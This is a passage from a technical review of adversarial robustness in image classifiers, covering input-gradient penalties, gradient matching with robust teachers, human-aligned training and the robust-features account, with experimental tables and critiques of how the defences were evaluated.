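Each participant looked at 30 altered images, one for every combination of ten original digits and three networks (undefended, distilled and penalised). The images came from either MNIST or SVHN, and all had fooled the network they were made for. For MNIST, the researchers used an attack that repeatedly changes one or two pixels to make the target digit more likely and the other digits less likely. For SVHN, they used many small steps of the targeted gradient attack. The participants did not know the original digit. They typed the most plausible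 and second most plausible labels, or "N/A" if none seemed plausible.

"Read as target" in the table means the participant's first choice was the attacker's target. "Reasonable mistake" means the participant named the target as either choice or found the image unrecognisable.

| Dataset and measure | Penalised | Undefended | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, read as target | 16.4% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
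| SVHN, read as target | 46.3% | 40.0% | 1.7% |
| MNIST, reasonable mistake | 41.8% | 26.0% | 23.5% |
| SVHN, reasonable mistake | 81.5% | 63.3% | 25.4% |

On MNIST, people read the penalised network's adversarial examples as the target class far more often than the undefended network's, though only in about one case in six. On SVHN, the undefended network's examples were almost as convincing as the penalised network's. The difference in unreasonable mistakes between the two networks was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold on either dataset (p = 0.07 on MNIST and 0.08 on SVHN).

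These percentages are based on few answers. Eleven people each judged ten images per network, which gives 110 answers per network split across both datasets, so 2.0% probably represents one answer and 16.4% about nine. Under the definition of a reasonable mistake, a network also gets credit for an image that nobody can read.

Afterwards, the participants compared large grids of altered MNIST digits from the three networks. Everyone who wrote comments noted a clear difference between the penalised network and the other two. Some found its examples "actually fairly convincing", and many saw no difference between the undefended and distilled networks.

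The study did not include an adversarially trained network, so it cannot show whether the penalty produces more recognisable changes than adversarial training does. Unlike the penalty in the accuracy tests, the study's penalty limited how strongly the pixels affect the summed log-probabilities of all classes, and did not use the correct label. The networks also trained for only four epochs (passes over the data).

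### Smooth gradients, sparse gradients and hidden features

Ross and Doshi-Velez also plotted the input gradients as images. The gradients of the penalised networks looked smoother and easier to interpret than those of the undefended and distilled networks, and those of the adversarially trained networks fell in between. Ross and Doshi-Velez made no quantitative claim about these differences.

Ross and Doshi-Velez did not measure sparsity, and a squared ℓ2 penalty makes gradients small and smooth without favouring zeros. Ross's thesis lists sparse gradients as a separate direction for future work. Ross and Doshi-Velez also did not examine hidden layers, so their experiments do not show whether single units or whole representations became easier to recognise. People often cite the paper as showing that a gradient penalty gives a network the features of a robust one, which is more than it tested.

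The comparison with adversarial training has another weakness: the baseline trained only on one-step attacks, and such training can leave a network with no resistance to PGD. The paper's conclusion that the penalty matches or beats adversarial training therefore applies to a weak form of adversarial training and mostly to transferred attacks.

### Finite differences and the first ImageNet networks

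Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, worked out when a small gradient does protect an image. Let m(x) be the margin, which is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. No perturbation of size up to ε can change the prediction if

$$m(x) - \omega(\varepsilon) \;>\; \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_*$$

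The norm on the right is the dual of the attacker's norm, and ω(ε) is the largest error of the linear approximation for perturbations up to size ε. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.8 and the next most likely class 0.1, so the margin is 0.7. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a gradient whose ℓ1 norm is 10, the linear part of an attack can reduce the margin by at most 0.31. The predicted class cannot change if ω(8/255) is below the remaining 0.39.

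Robustness therefore requires a large margin and low curvature as well as a small gradient. In the one-layer example above, doubling the weights increases the margin and shrinks the gradient at the image, but the output bends more sharply between the image and the boundary, so ω grows. Finlay and Oberman could only estimate ω by sampling, and on some test images the estimated bound was wrong.

They also replaced double backpropagation, which they considered too slow for large networks, with a finite difference. Their algorithm computes the input gradient g, rescales it to a direction d of length 1 and treats d as fixed. It then moves the image a distance h along d and compares the losses at the two points:

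$$\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2 \;\approx\; \left(\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

Ordinary backpropagation can differentiate the right-hand side with respect to the weights, so no second derivatives are needed. On CIFAR-10, this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation. To defend against ℓ∞ attacks, the algorithm uses the signs of the gradient entries as the direction, which gives a squared ℓ1 penalty. Training does now involve images altered by an FGSM step, but with h = 0.01 and pixel values from 0 to 1, each CIFAR-10 colour value changes by only about a twentieth of the gap between adjacent brightness levels.

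Finlay and Oberman expected finite differences to reduce curvature too, because the loss at the second point also depends on how the loss curves between the two points. Measured values of ω did fall sharply in the penalised networks.

The comparison between the penalty and seven-step PGD training used 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and ℓ∞ budgets. Each image was attacked with PGD and three other methods, and only the closest adversarial example found by any of them was counted.

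| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| PGD with budget 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| PGD with budget 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as slightly better than penalising gradients, by about 5%. At 8/255, this holds for the network adversarially trained with the smaller budget, but the one trained with the matching budget was 12.7 points ahead of the best penalised network. The penalised network was more accurate on clean images and trained in less than half the time.

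A method that shrinks gradients could cause gradient masking. One of the three other attacks, the Boundary attack, uses no gradients. Even so, PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, as expected if the gradients remained useful. Finlay and Oberman also applied randomized smoothing, whose guarantee does not depend on any attack. They smoothed a separate network trained with an ℓ2 penalty, and the resulting classifier was provably correct within an ℓ2 distance of 0.25 on 53% of images, compared with 10% for the undefended network. Two methods designed for smoothing reached 60% and 74%. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the network on its own, but masking does not easily explain the gain.

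On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 with the penalty in about 34 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training. They used a lenient measure of accuracy, counting a prediction as correct if the right label was among the top five of 1,000. The penalty raised this accuracy from 9.8% to 47.2% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, but only from 1.1% to 4.1% at 8/255. They penalised the squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient, which does not match an ℓ∞ attack, so another norm might have done better. They did not compare the results with an adversarially trained network because training one would have taken too long.

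### Near parity on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, made that comparison with a vision transformer called Swin. They used double backpropagation and the plain ℓ1 norm:

$$0.8\,L(\theta,x,y) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_1$$

Here ε is 4/255, and σ = 0.225 converts it to the scale of the network's rescaled inputs. If the loss and the penalty had equal weights, this would be the first-order approximation of adversarial training, but the researchers gave the penalty 1.5 times the weight of the loss.

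Training started from a standard network trained on ImageNet and continued for 100 epochs with either the input-gradient penalty or three-step PGD training. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at three ℓ∞ budgets.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ℓ1 gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

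At a budget of 4/255, the penalised network reached 92% of the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained one. The gap was smaller at lower budgets, though Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that it might have been wider there if the adversarial training had also used a lower budget. A batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 2.94 with PGD adversarial training and 0.75 with ordinary training. Increasing the penalty's weight to 1.4 raised robust accuracy to 52.48% and reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

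This experiment comes closer than Ross and Doshi-Velez's to making an existing standard network robust. But 100 epochs took roughly a week on eight data-centre graphics cards, so it amounts to retraining the network rather than slightly correcting it.

The evidence against gradient masking is also much stronger than it was for the earlier work. Doubling the number of steps in the gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points, and adding more attacks raised it by 0.08 points. Accuracy was 63.59% on examples transferred from the adversarially trained network and about 54% under a direct PGD attack with 100steps. Without masking, the direct attack would be expected to lower accuracy more, as it did here.

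The team found a similar gap on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network. Training with the penalty gave 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 77.74% clean accuracy, compared with 42.05% and 69.81% for adversarial training. Neither robust accuracy is high by current standards, and both are below that of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network.

### The role of smooth activation functions

Several earlier groups had found gradient penalties much weaker than adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this largely to ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input becomes positive. Swin uses GELU, a similar function whose slope changes smoothly.

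The ReLU's corner at zero matters because double backpropagation relies on second derivatives. A ReLU unit's slope is constant on each side of the corner, so its second derivative there is zero. The update therefore does not account for how the gradient would change if the unit switched on or off, and a step that should lower the penalty may raise it.

To test this, the researchers replaced the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, both smooth functions. This reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they briefly retrained each network. They then trained the smooth networks and a ReLU version for 50 epochs with each method.

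| Activation function | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Changing from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the penalty but by only 1 point with adversarial training. Even in smooth networks, training collapsed unless the optimiser adapted its step sizes and began with a very low learning rate, because the gradient norm changes drastically in the first updates.

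Finlay and Oberman did obtain some robustness with ReLU networks. This may be partly because their finite difference compares the loss at two separate points, so it can be affected by a corner in the loss between them. They also used different penalties and datasets, and no experiment has isolated the cause.

### Edges and near-zero entries in the penalised gradients

The penalty made gradients look like those of an adversarially trained network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues correlated the logarithm of the gradient's size at each pixel with the logarithm of the edge strength there. The correlation was −0.44 for the standard Swin network and +0.57 for both the penalised and the adversarially trained one. The standard network's gradients therefore tended to be larger in flat regions, while those of the other two tended to be larger along edges. This supports the view that recognisable gradients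 do not require training on adversarial examples, although edge strength is only a rough substitute for human judgement.

However, the adversarially trained network had sparser gradients than the penalised one, with more entries very close to zero, even though its average entry was slightly larger. Almost all the difference came from the green channel. The researchers could not explain this, and penalising the green channel twice as heavily slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

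This result fits poorly with the dual-norm explanation of sparsity, which suggests that an explicit ℓ1 penalty should give much the same gradients as ℓ∞ adversarial training. It does not refute that explanation, because the approximation is only first-order and the extra entries are tiny, between about 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁹. They might barely change the Gini index or Hoyer sparsity, which depend mostly on the relative sizes of the larger entries, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reported neither measure.

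### Curvature away from the training images

The penalty measures the slope of the loss only at the original images, which helps explain the remaining gap in robust accuracy. At those images, the penalised and adversarially trained Swin networks had the same average ℓ2 gradient norm, 0.31, and nearly the same curvature. As Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved images in the direction of a PGD attack, both gradient and curvature grew faster in the penalised network, so its loss had risen more by the time the perturbation reached full size.

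Applying the penalty at PGD-perturbed images closed the gap. One further epoch of this training, starting from the adversarially trained network, raised robust accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49%. However, this variant requires running the attack during training again, which takes extra computation. Applying the penalty at images with random noise raised robust accuracy only slightly, from 51.66% to 52.04%.

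One-step adversarial training is another alternative that takes little compute, but with the same Swin architecture it collapsed after epoch 43. By epoch 57, the network was 52% accurate under FGSM and only 9.78% accurate under 100 steps of PGD. Training with the gradient penalty did not collapse in this way.

More recent work has varied what the penalty controls. *DeepDefense* (2025) aligns the gradient at each layer with that layer's input. A perturbation at right angles to the input then has no first-order effect on the loss, though curvature can still make it harmful. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reduces curvature indirectly, through the choice of optimiser settings. It aims to keep explanations stable under attack rather than to keep predictions correct.

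Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, examined how smooth an activation function should be. They used families of functions whose bend can be adjusted, and measured the bend by the largest second derivative. With three methods of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when this value was between 4 and 10. Smoother functions limited what the networks could learn, and sharper ones led to solutions that generalised less well. Yu and colleagues trained only one network per setting, so small differences may be due to chance.

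The largest second derivative is 0.5 for SiLU and about 0.8 for GELU, well below that range. Sharper smooth functions might therefore improve the networks of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, although Yu and colleagues tested only adversarial training. A gradient penalty may need a smoother function because its updates use second derivatives.

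## Training a network to imitate robust gradients or human judgements

A gradient penalty limits the size of a network's input gradients, and as a side effect the gradients follow the edges of objects. Other researchers instead train a network to have human-aligned gradients or representations, then test whether it resists attack. If it does, human alignment may be a cause of robustness rather than only a by-product. The main difficulty is that this training can also change other properties that affect robustness, especially the size of the gradients.

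### Saliency maps from a robust teacher

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, used a robust network as a teacher and trained a second network, the student, to have similar saliency maps. Their method, Interpretation Regularization, adds two terms to the ordinary loss:

$$L(\theta,x,y) \;-\; \lambda_d\cos\big(g_y(x),\,I(x)\big) \;+\; \lambda_m\,\|g_y(x)\|_2$$

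Here g_y(x) is the gradient of the student's score for the correct class, and I(x) is the target map for the image. The cosine depends only on direction, so the λ_d term controls the gradient's direction and the λ_m term controls its size.

To make the targets, the team adversarially trained a network with an ℓ2 budget and averaged its gradient over 50 noisy copies of each training image (SmoothGrad). They then zeroed every entry within one standard deviation of the map's mean, which removes faint noise and makes the targets sparse. They trained the student only on unaltered images.

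The strongest attack in these experiments was PGD with 40 steps and three random starts. Noack and colleagues averaged accuracy over the starts, which is more lenient than counting an image as a failure if any start succeeds. The table shows results for a large residual network on CIFAR-10. The last row is the teacher, and "shuffled" means the team moved the pixels of each target map to random positions.

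| Training | Clean | ℓ2, 80/255 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00% | 11.84% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Penalty on gradient size only | 85.41% | 58.96% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| Shuffled maps from the robust teacher | 85.70% | 58.20% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| SmoothGrad maps from a standard network | 84.39% | 53.84% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
| Plain gradients from the robust teacher | 85.39% | 62.45% | 39.93% | 8.20% |
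| SmoothGrad maps from the robust teacher | 85.69% | 63.71% | 46.64% | 14.25% |
| Adversarial (ℓ2, 80/255) | 90.34% | 75.14% | 59.43% | 25.37% |

Shuffled maps contain no recognisable pattern, but the λ_m term still shrinks the student's gradients, so this row estimates the effect of smaller gradients alone. Under the ℓ2 attack, training with shuffled maps raised accuracy by 46 points, and intact maps raised it by 52. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the gains were 28 points with shuffled maps and 46 with intact ones. At 8/255, they were 2 and 14. On CIFAR-10, smaller gradients therefore account for most of the resistance to weak attacks but little of the resistance to strong ones.

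The split was different on MNIST, where shuffled maps gave almost no protection against an ℓ2 attack but most of the gain against an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.2. As Noack and colleagues increased the share of shuffled pixels in the MNIST maps from 10% to 100%, the student's gradients became smaller, but its robust accuracy fell. On both datasets, the penalty on gradient size produced smaller gradients than Interpretation Regularization but lower robust accuracy. The direction of the gradient therefore matters as well as its size.

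It is less clear that the direction has to be recognisable to people. Noack and colleagues argue that it does, because SmoothGrad maps look cleaner than plain gradients and usually produced more robust students. But SmoothGrad maps from a standard network were no better than shuffled maps, even though some of them pick out a bird's head or the rear of an aeroplane. SmoothGrad also averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, which gives the student information about how the teacher responds near that image. This could help even if the maps looked no cleaner.

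The sparsity of the targets doesn't explain the gain either, because a shuffled map has the same number of zeros as the original. However, the students could not match the shuffled maps closely, so their own gradients may have been less sparse.

Interpretation Regularization needs an adversarially trained teacher, and Noack and colleagues do not propose it as a practical defence. The student was less robust than its teacher in every CIFAR-10 test. On MNIST, the student did better under strong ℓ∞ attacks (41.2% accuracy compared with the teacher's 32.1% at a perturbation budget of 0.25), but the teacher had trained only against ℓ2 attacks.

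### Matching gradients across tasks

Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, took a teacher network adversarially trained on one dataset, froze it, and trained a new final classifier for a different target dataset. They then trained a student network, which could have a different architecture, to classify unaltered images from the target dataset while matching the teacher's input gradients.

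The student's loss has three parts:

$$L(\theta,x,y) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,L_{\text{adv}} \;+\; \lambda_{\text{diff}}\,\|J_s(x)-J_t(x)\|_2^2$$

J_s and J_t are the loss gradients of the student and the teacher for the same image. The last term penalises differences between them pixel by pixel. The middle term uses a discriminator D, a small network that estimates the probability that a gradient came from the teacher:

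$$L_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(J_t)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-D(J_s)\big)\big]$$

The discriminator trains to raise this quantity by telling the two kinds of gradient apart, and the student trains to lower it by making its gradients look like the teacher's. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks, neither of which trains on adversarial examples.

The results below are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The teachers were trained on MNIST or Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. The rows marked "new classifier" are for robust networks trained on these datasets, with only their final layers retrained on CIFAR-10.

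| Network | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network, new classifier | 33.4% | 0.15% | 0.12% | – |
| Student of the MNIST teacher | 93.6% | 56.9% | 43.5% | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet network, new classifier | 77.2% | 28.0% | 24.9% | 22.5% |
| Student, images enlarged by interpolation | 88.7% | 47.6% | 45.1% | 43.0% |
| Student, images enlarged by a learned filter | 93.2% | 44.5% | 32.4% | 18.7% |
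| Adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 47.3% | 45.9% | 45.3% |

The researchers used a different method for each of the Tiny-ImageNet teacher's two students to enlarge CIFAR-10 images to the teacher's input size. They also gave the discriminator term five times as much weight for the student with interpolation. That student's accuracy came within 2.3 points of the adversarially trained network's under 100 steps of PGD, and by then it had nearly stopped falling. This is good evidence that robustness carried over, at least against PGD. The researchers did not use AutoAttack.

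The result with the MNIST teacher is much less certain. The student's accuracy dropped by 13 points between 10 and 20 attack steps, and the researchers did not report a longer attack. The student with the learned filter lost almost 14 more points between 20 and 100 steps, so the 43.5% accuracy with the MNIST teacher is probably too high.

Another student, trained with images padded at random positions, shows a sign of gradient masking. Its accuracy was 35.8% under one step of FGSM and 37.6% under 100 steps of PGD, so PGD missed some adversarial examples that FGSM found. A 100-step attack should lower accuracy at least as much as a single step.

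On CIFAR-100, a student of a CIFAR-10 teacher reached 62.4% clean accuracy and 21.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 60.4% and 23.5% for adversarial training. Most of the student's robustness depended on the discriminator, since robust accuracy was 3.9% without it and 16.0% without the pixel-by-pixel term. The strongest attack on students trained on Tiny-ImageNet was five-step PGD, which is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

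Chan and colleagues did not test the effect of the gradients' direction separately from that of their size. Robust networks tend to have small gradients, and matching them can shrink the student's gradients too. Some of the gain may therefore come from the same effect that Noack and colleagues obtained with shuffled maps, but the experiments do not measure how much.

The team's theoretical explanation relies on an earlier result about the distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary. In a linear approximation, this distance has an upper limit that rises as the gradient aligns better with the image. They argue that matching the gradients passes this limit from teacher to student. However, a high upper limit does not guarantee that a network is robust.

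They also suggest that a teacher can be robust in the sense of keeping its predictions under attack, even if many of those predictions are wrong. This doesn't fit the MNIST network in the table, whose accuracy fell from 33.4% to 0.12%, so nearly all its correct predictions changed. If its student is robust at all, the student did not simply copy the teacher's resistance on CIFAR-10 images. The MNIST teacher's gradients were sparse, while the student's showed some of the object, so robustness, sparsity and recognisable gradients did not occur together in this case.

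One training epoch took 347 seconds for a student and 815 seconds for seven-step adversarial training, but training a student saves time only if a robust teacher already exists.

### Aligned gradients without a robust teacher

A robust teacher complicates the causal question, because its gradients may pass on robustness for reasons unrelated to how they look. Ganz and colleagues avoided this problem by building target gradients without any robust classifier. Their loss aligns the gradient of every class score f_k with a target g(x, k):

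$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\sum_{k}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_k(x),\,g(x,k)\big)\Big]$$

The cosine ignores length, so this loss has no explicit penalty on the size of the gradients. Training uses only unaltered images. The team tried four kinds of target:

- **One image:** the difference between an arbitrary training image of class k and the current image x.
- **Class mean:** the difference between the average of all training images of class k and x.
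- **Nearest neighbour:** the difference between x and the most similar image, by ℓ2 distance, in a limited sample from class k.
- **Diffusion model:** a gradient computed with an image generator.

For the last kind, a diffusion model estimates how to change a noisy image xₜ to make it more probable, either as an image of class k or as an image of any class. Bayes' rule turns the difference between the two into the gradient of a classifier:

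$$\nabla \log p(k\mid x_t) = \nabla\log p(x_t\mid k) - \nabla\log p(x_t)$$

At low noise, the two terms on the right are almost the same, and their difference shows nothing recognisable. At high noise, the difference is mostly unrelated to the original image. Ganz and colleagues therefore chose intermediate noise levels.

They tested the resulting networks with AutoAttack, the strongest evaluation of any training method in this section. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

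| Training | Clean | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| One image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |

All four targets made the network more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by 12 to 15 points. With the diffusion model, robust accuracy under the ℓ2 attack was close to that of adversarial training, but under ℓ∞ attacks it was well below that of a network adversarially trained against them. Ganz and colleagues suspect that their loss works better against ℓ2 attacks because the cosine is based on Euclidean geometry.

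Increasing λ made large targeted changes to an image look more like the intended class and raised robust accuracy. The loss also helped existing methods. For example, adding it to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised accuracy at 8/255 from 43.54% to 45.78%.

Results on other datasets and architectures were mixed. On STL, which has only 5,000 labelled training images, training with the diffusion targets gave 43.53% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, compared with 28.30% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, it gave 8.24% at 8/255, compared with 14.63% for adversarial training. A vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 with diffusion targets reached 61.02% under the ℓ2 attack, compared with 42.99% for adversarial training, which works poorly for transformers trained from scratch on small datasets. With the three simpler targets, the transformer reached only 14% to 15% under the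 ℓ2 attack and about 0.2% under the ℓ∞ attack. Training towards aligned gradients can therefore produce robustness, but how much depends heavily on the target and the network.

A small two-dimensional experiment by Ganz and colleagues suggests how this works. They placed clusters of points from two classes alternately along a straight line. A network trained in the ordinary way classified every test point correctly, but its decision boundary ran close to the line, and a PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. With nearest-neighbour targets, the boundary stayed farther from the points and accuracy under PGD was 75.5%.

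Every target in this experiment joins two points on the line, so it points along the line. Training therefore discourages gradients that point away from the data, the off-manifold gradients that Srinivas and colleagues think cause noisy gradient pictures. On this account, training makes the network less sensitive to implausible changes, which produces both aligned gradients and robustness, and neither has to cause the other.

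The class-mean target also shows that robustness can come from something much simpler than human perception. Suppose the score for class k falls with the squared distance from the class average μ_k:

$$f_k(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|x-\mu_k\|_2^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla_x f_k(x) = \mu_k - x$$

This score matches the class-mean target perfectly. Classifying by it assigns each image to the nearest class average, which is a poor way to classify photographs but gives smooth scores and flat decision boundaries. A network that moves partway towards such scores could become more robust for this reason, without using features that people recognise.

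The simpler targets are also far from sparse. The difference between two photographs is nonzero at almost every pixel, and both photographs are faintly visible in it. Networks can evidently gain robustness from dense targets, at least against ℓ2 attacks.

The diffusion targets do not come from a robust classifier, but they approximate the gradients of a classifier that works on noisy images. Randomized smoothing makes a classifier robust by averaging over noise, so this may be part of their advantage over the simpler targets. The main experiments also include no shuffled targets like those of Noack and colleagues, and the gradients may have changed size even without a size penalty. The experiments show that training towards these targets causes some robustness, but not that the human-aligned appearance of the gradients is the cause.

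### Human similarity judgements and brain data

Training on human judgements aligns a network with people more directly than training on gradients that merely look right. People can group a dog and a fish together as living things, although the two look very different. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Muttenthaler and colleagues used a method called AligNet to train vision networks to reproduce such relations.

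The Decoder's *Human-aligned AI models prove more robust and reliable* describes how researchers fine-tuned a version of SigLIP, a network for images and text, on human judgements from THINGS, a collection of object images. This network then stood in for human judges and produced similarity scores for millions of synthetic images. The team fine-tuned other networks, including vision transformers, with these scores as targets, so most of the training signal was a network's prediction of human judgements.

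The aligned networks agreed with people much more often, especially in abstract comparisons. They also did better on BREEDS, a benchmark in which the test images differ systematically from the training images. Their accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

These tests measure performance under natural shifts. ImageNet-A, whose "A" stands for "adversarial", consists of unaltered photographs that an earlier network had misclassified. The tests use no perturbations computed against the network being tested, so there is no budget ε. The Decoder reports no test with crafted perturbations, so the gains are not evidence of adversarial robustness.

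There is also little reason to expect one kind of robustness to follow from the other. Training on similarity scores determines how a network relates whole images to each other, but it doesn't directly limit how far an image's representation moves when an attacker changes its pixels by a few brightness steps. Running AutoAttack on the same networks before and after the alignment would show whether it makes them more adversarially robust.

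Other researchers have used the brain as a model. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, cite two examples. Li and colleagues (2019), whose work predates AutoAttack, used neural recordings from mice to regularise image classifiers and reported greater robustness. Dapello and colleagues (2020) placed a block that simulates V1, the first area of the primate visual cortex to process images, at the front of convolutional networks. They reported more resistance to white-box attacks with no loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet. This method differs from the others in this section because it changes the architecture and does not train the network to match recordings.

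Hoak and colleagues wanted to include seven networks with the V1 block in a larger comparison, but AutoAttack could not run on them because the block altered or masked their gradients. They suggest that earlier work may have overestimated the robustness of such networks. The failed runs leave the original claim without strong support, though they don't prove that the networks are vulnerable. An adaptive attack designed for the block would be a better test.

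### Alignment benchmarks and robust accuracy across 144 networks

Hoak and colleagues then looked for a general relation between alignment and robustness in existing networks. They used 144 ImageNet classifiers and 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library that compares networks with biological vision. The neural benchmarks compare a network's activations with recordings from the visual cortex, the behavioural ones compare its answers with people's, and the engineering ones measure its accuracy on tasks such as recognising distorted images.

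The researchers attacked every network with AutoAttack at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. They chose these small budgets so that the less robust networks would not all score zero. The table gives the share of the variation in robust accuracy that each group's average score explains.

| Benchmarks | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
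| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

None of the relations at 1/255 is statistically significant, so even at an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, networks that resemble human or animal vision more closely on average are not noticeably more robust.

Single benchmarks did better. In an earlier preprint of the study, which covered 118 networks, Hoak and colleagues reported that the six benchmarks with the strongest positive correlations all measured selectivity for texture. They used this description for two kinds of benchmark. Some compare a network's activations with the responses of V1 and V2, two early areas of the visual cortex, to natural textures. Others use pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and give a higher score to networks that go by shape, so a high score means that texture has less influence on the network's answer.

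The published version reports the same pattern at the largest budget. The V2 texture benchmark had the highest correlation among the neural benchmarks, and the shape benchmarks had the highest among the engineering ones. But the correlations are modest, with the chart's colour scale running only to about 0.4 in either direction.

Hoak and colleagues suggest that improving a network on these benchmarks could make it more robust, but a correlation across trained networks can't show this. The 144 networks differ in architecture, training data and training method, and some had undergone adversarial training. If adversarial training makes networks both more robust and more reliant on shape, robustness and reliance on shape will be correlated even if shape has no effect on robustness. When the team grouped networks by their benchmark scores, the most robust ones formed a tight cluster, but this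 could also reflect similar training.

Feather and colleagues' metamer study gives a reason to suspect this, because its correlation between robustness and recognisability was not significant among adversarially trained networks alone. Hoak and colleagues did not report a separate result for adversarially trained networks. A causal test would start from identical networks, train some to rely more on shape or to match V2 responses to texture, and attack them all with AutoAttack.

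## Ordinary training on images rebuilt from robust features

Gradient penalties and imitation targets change the loss, but in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) changed the training images instead. They used a robust network to rebuild every image, then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way. The new network never trained on an adversarial example, so any robustness it gained over a standard network had to come from the rebuilt images.

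### Useful, robust and non-robust features

A feature, in this work, is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the picture looks. Ilyas and colleagues scale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, they call a feature ρ-useful, for some positive ρ, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho$$

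A useful feature is also robust if some correlation remains after an attacker has made it as misleading as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations, and the infimum gives the value under the worst of them. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even with γ = 0, so an attacker can make its correlation with the label negative.

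The example by Tsipras and colleagues contains both robust and non-robust features. The strong feature is robust because the attack lowers its correlation with the label only from 0.90 to 0.84. The weak features are useful but not robust, because the same attack reverses their correlation with the label.

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two normally distributed classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The best linear classifier has the weights Σ⁻¹μ, so it relies heavily on directions with little variance. Suppose μ is (1, 0.2) and the two variances are 1 and 0.01. The weights are 1 and 20, because the second feature has a small mean but varies very little. An attacker can cancel that feature's average signal with a change of only 0.2.

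For small ℓ2 budgets, and in a slightly relaxed version of the problem, robust training replaces Σ with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

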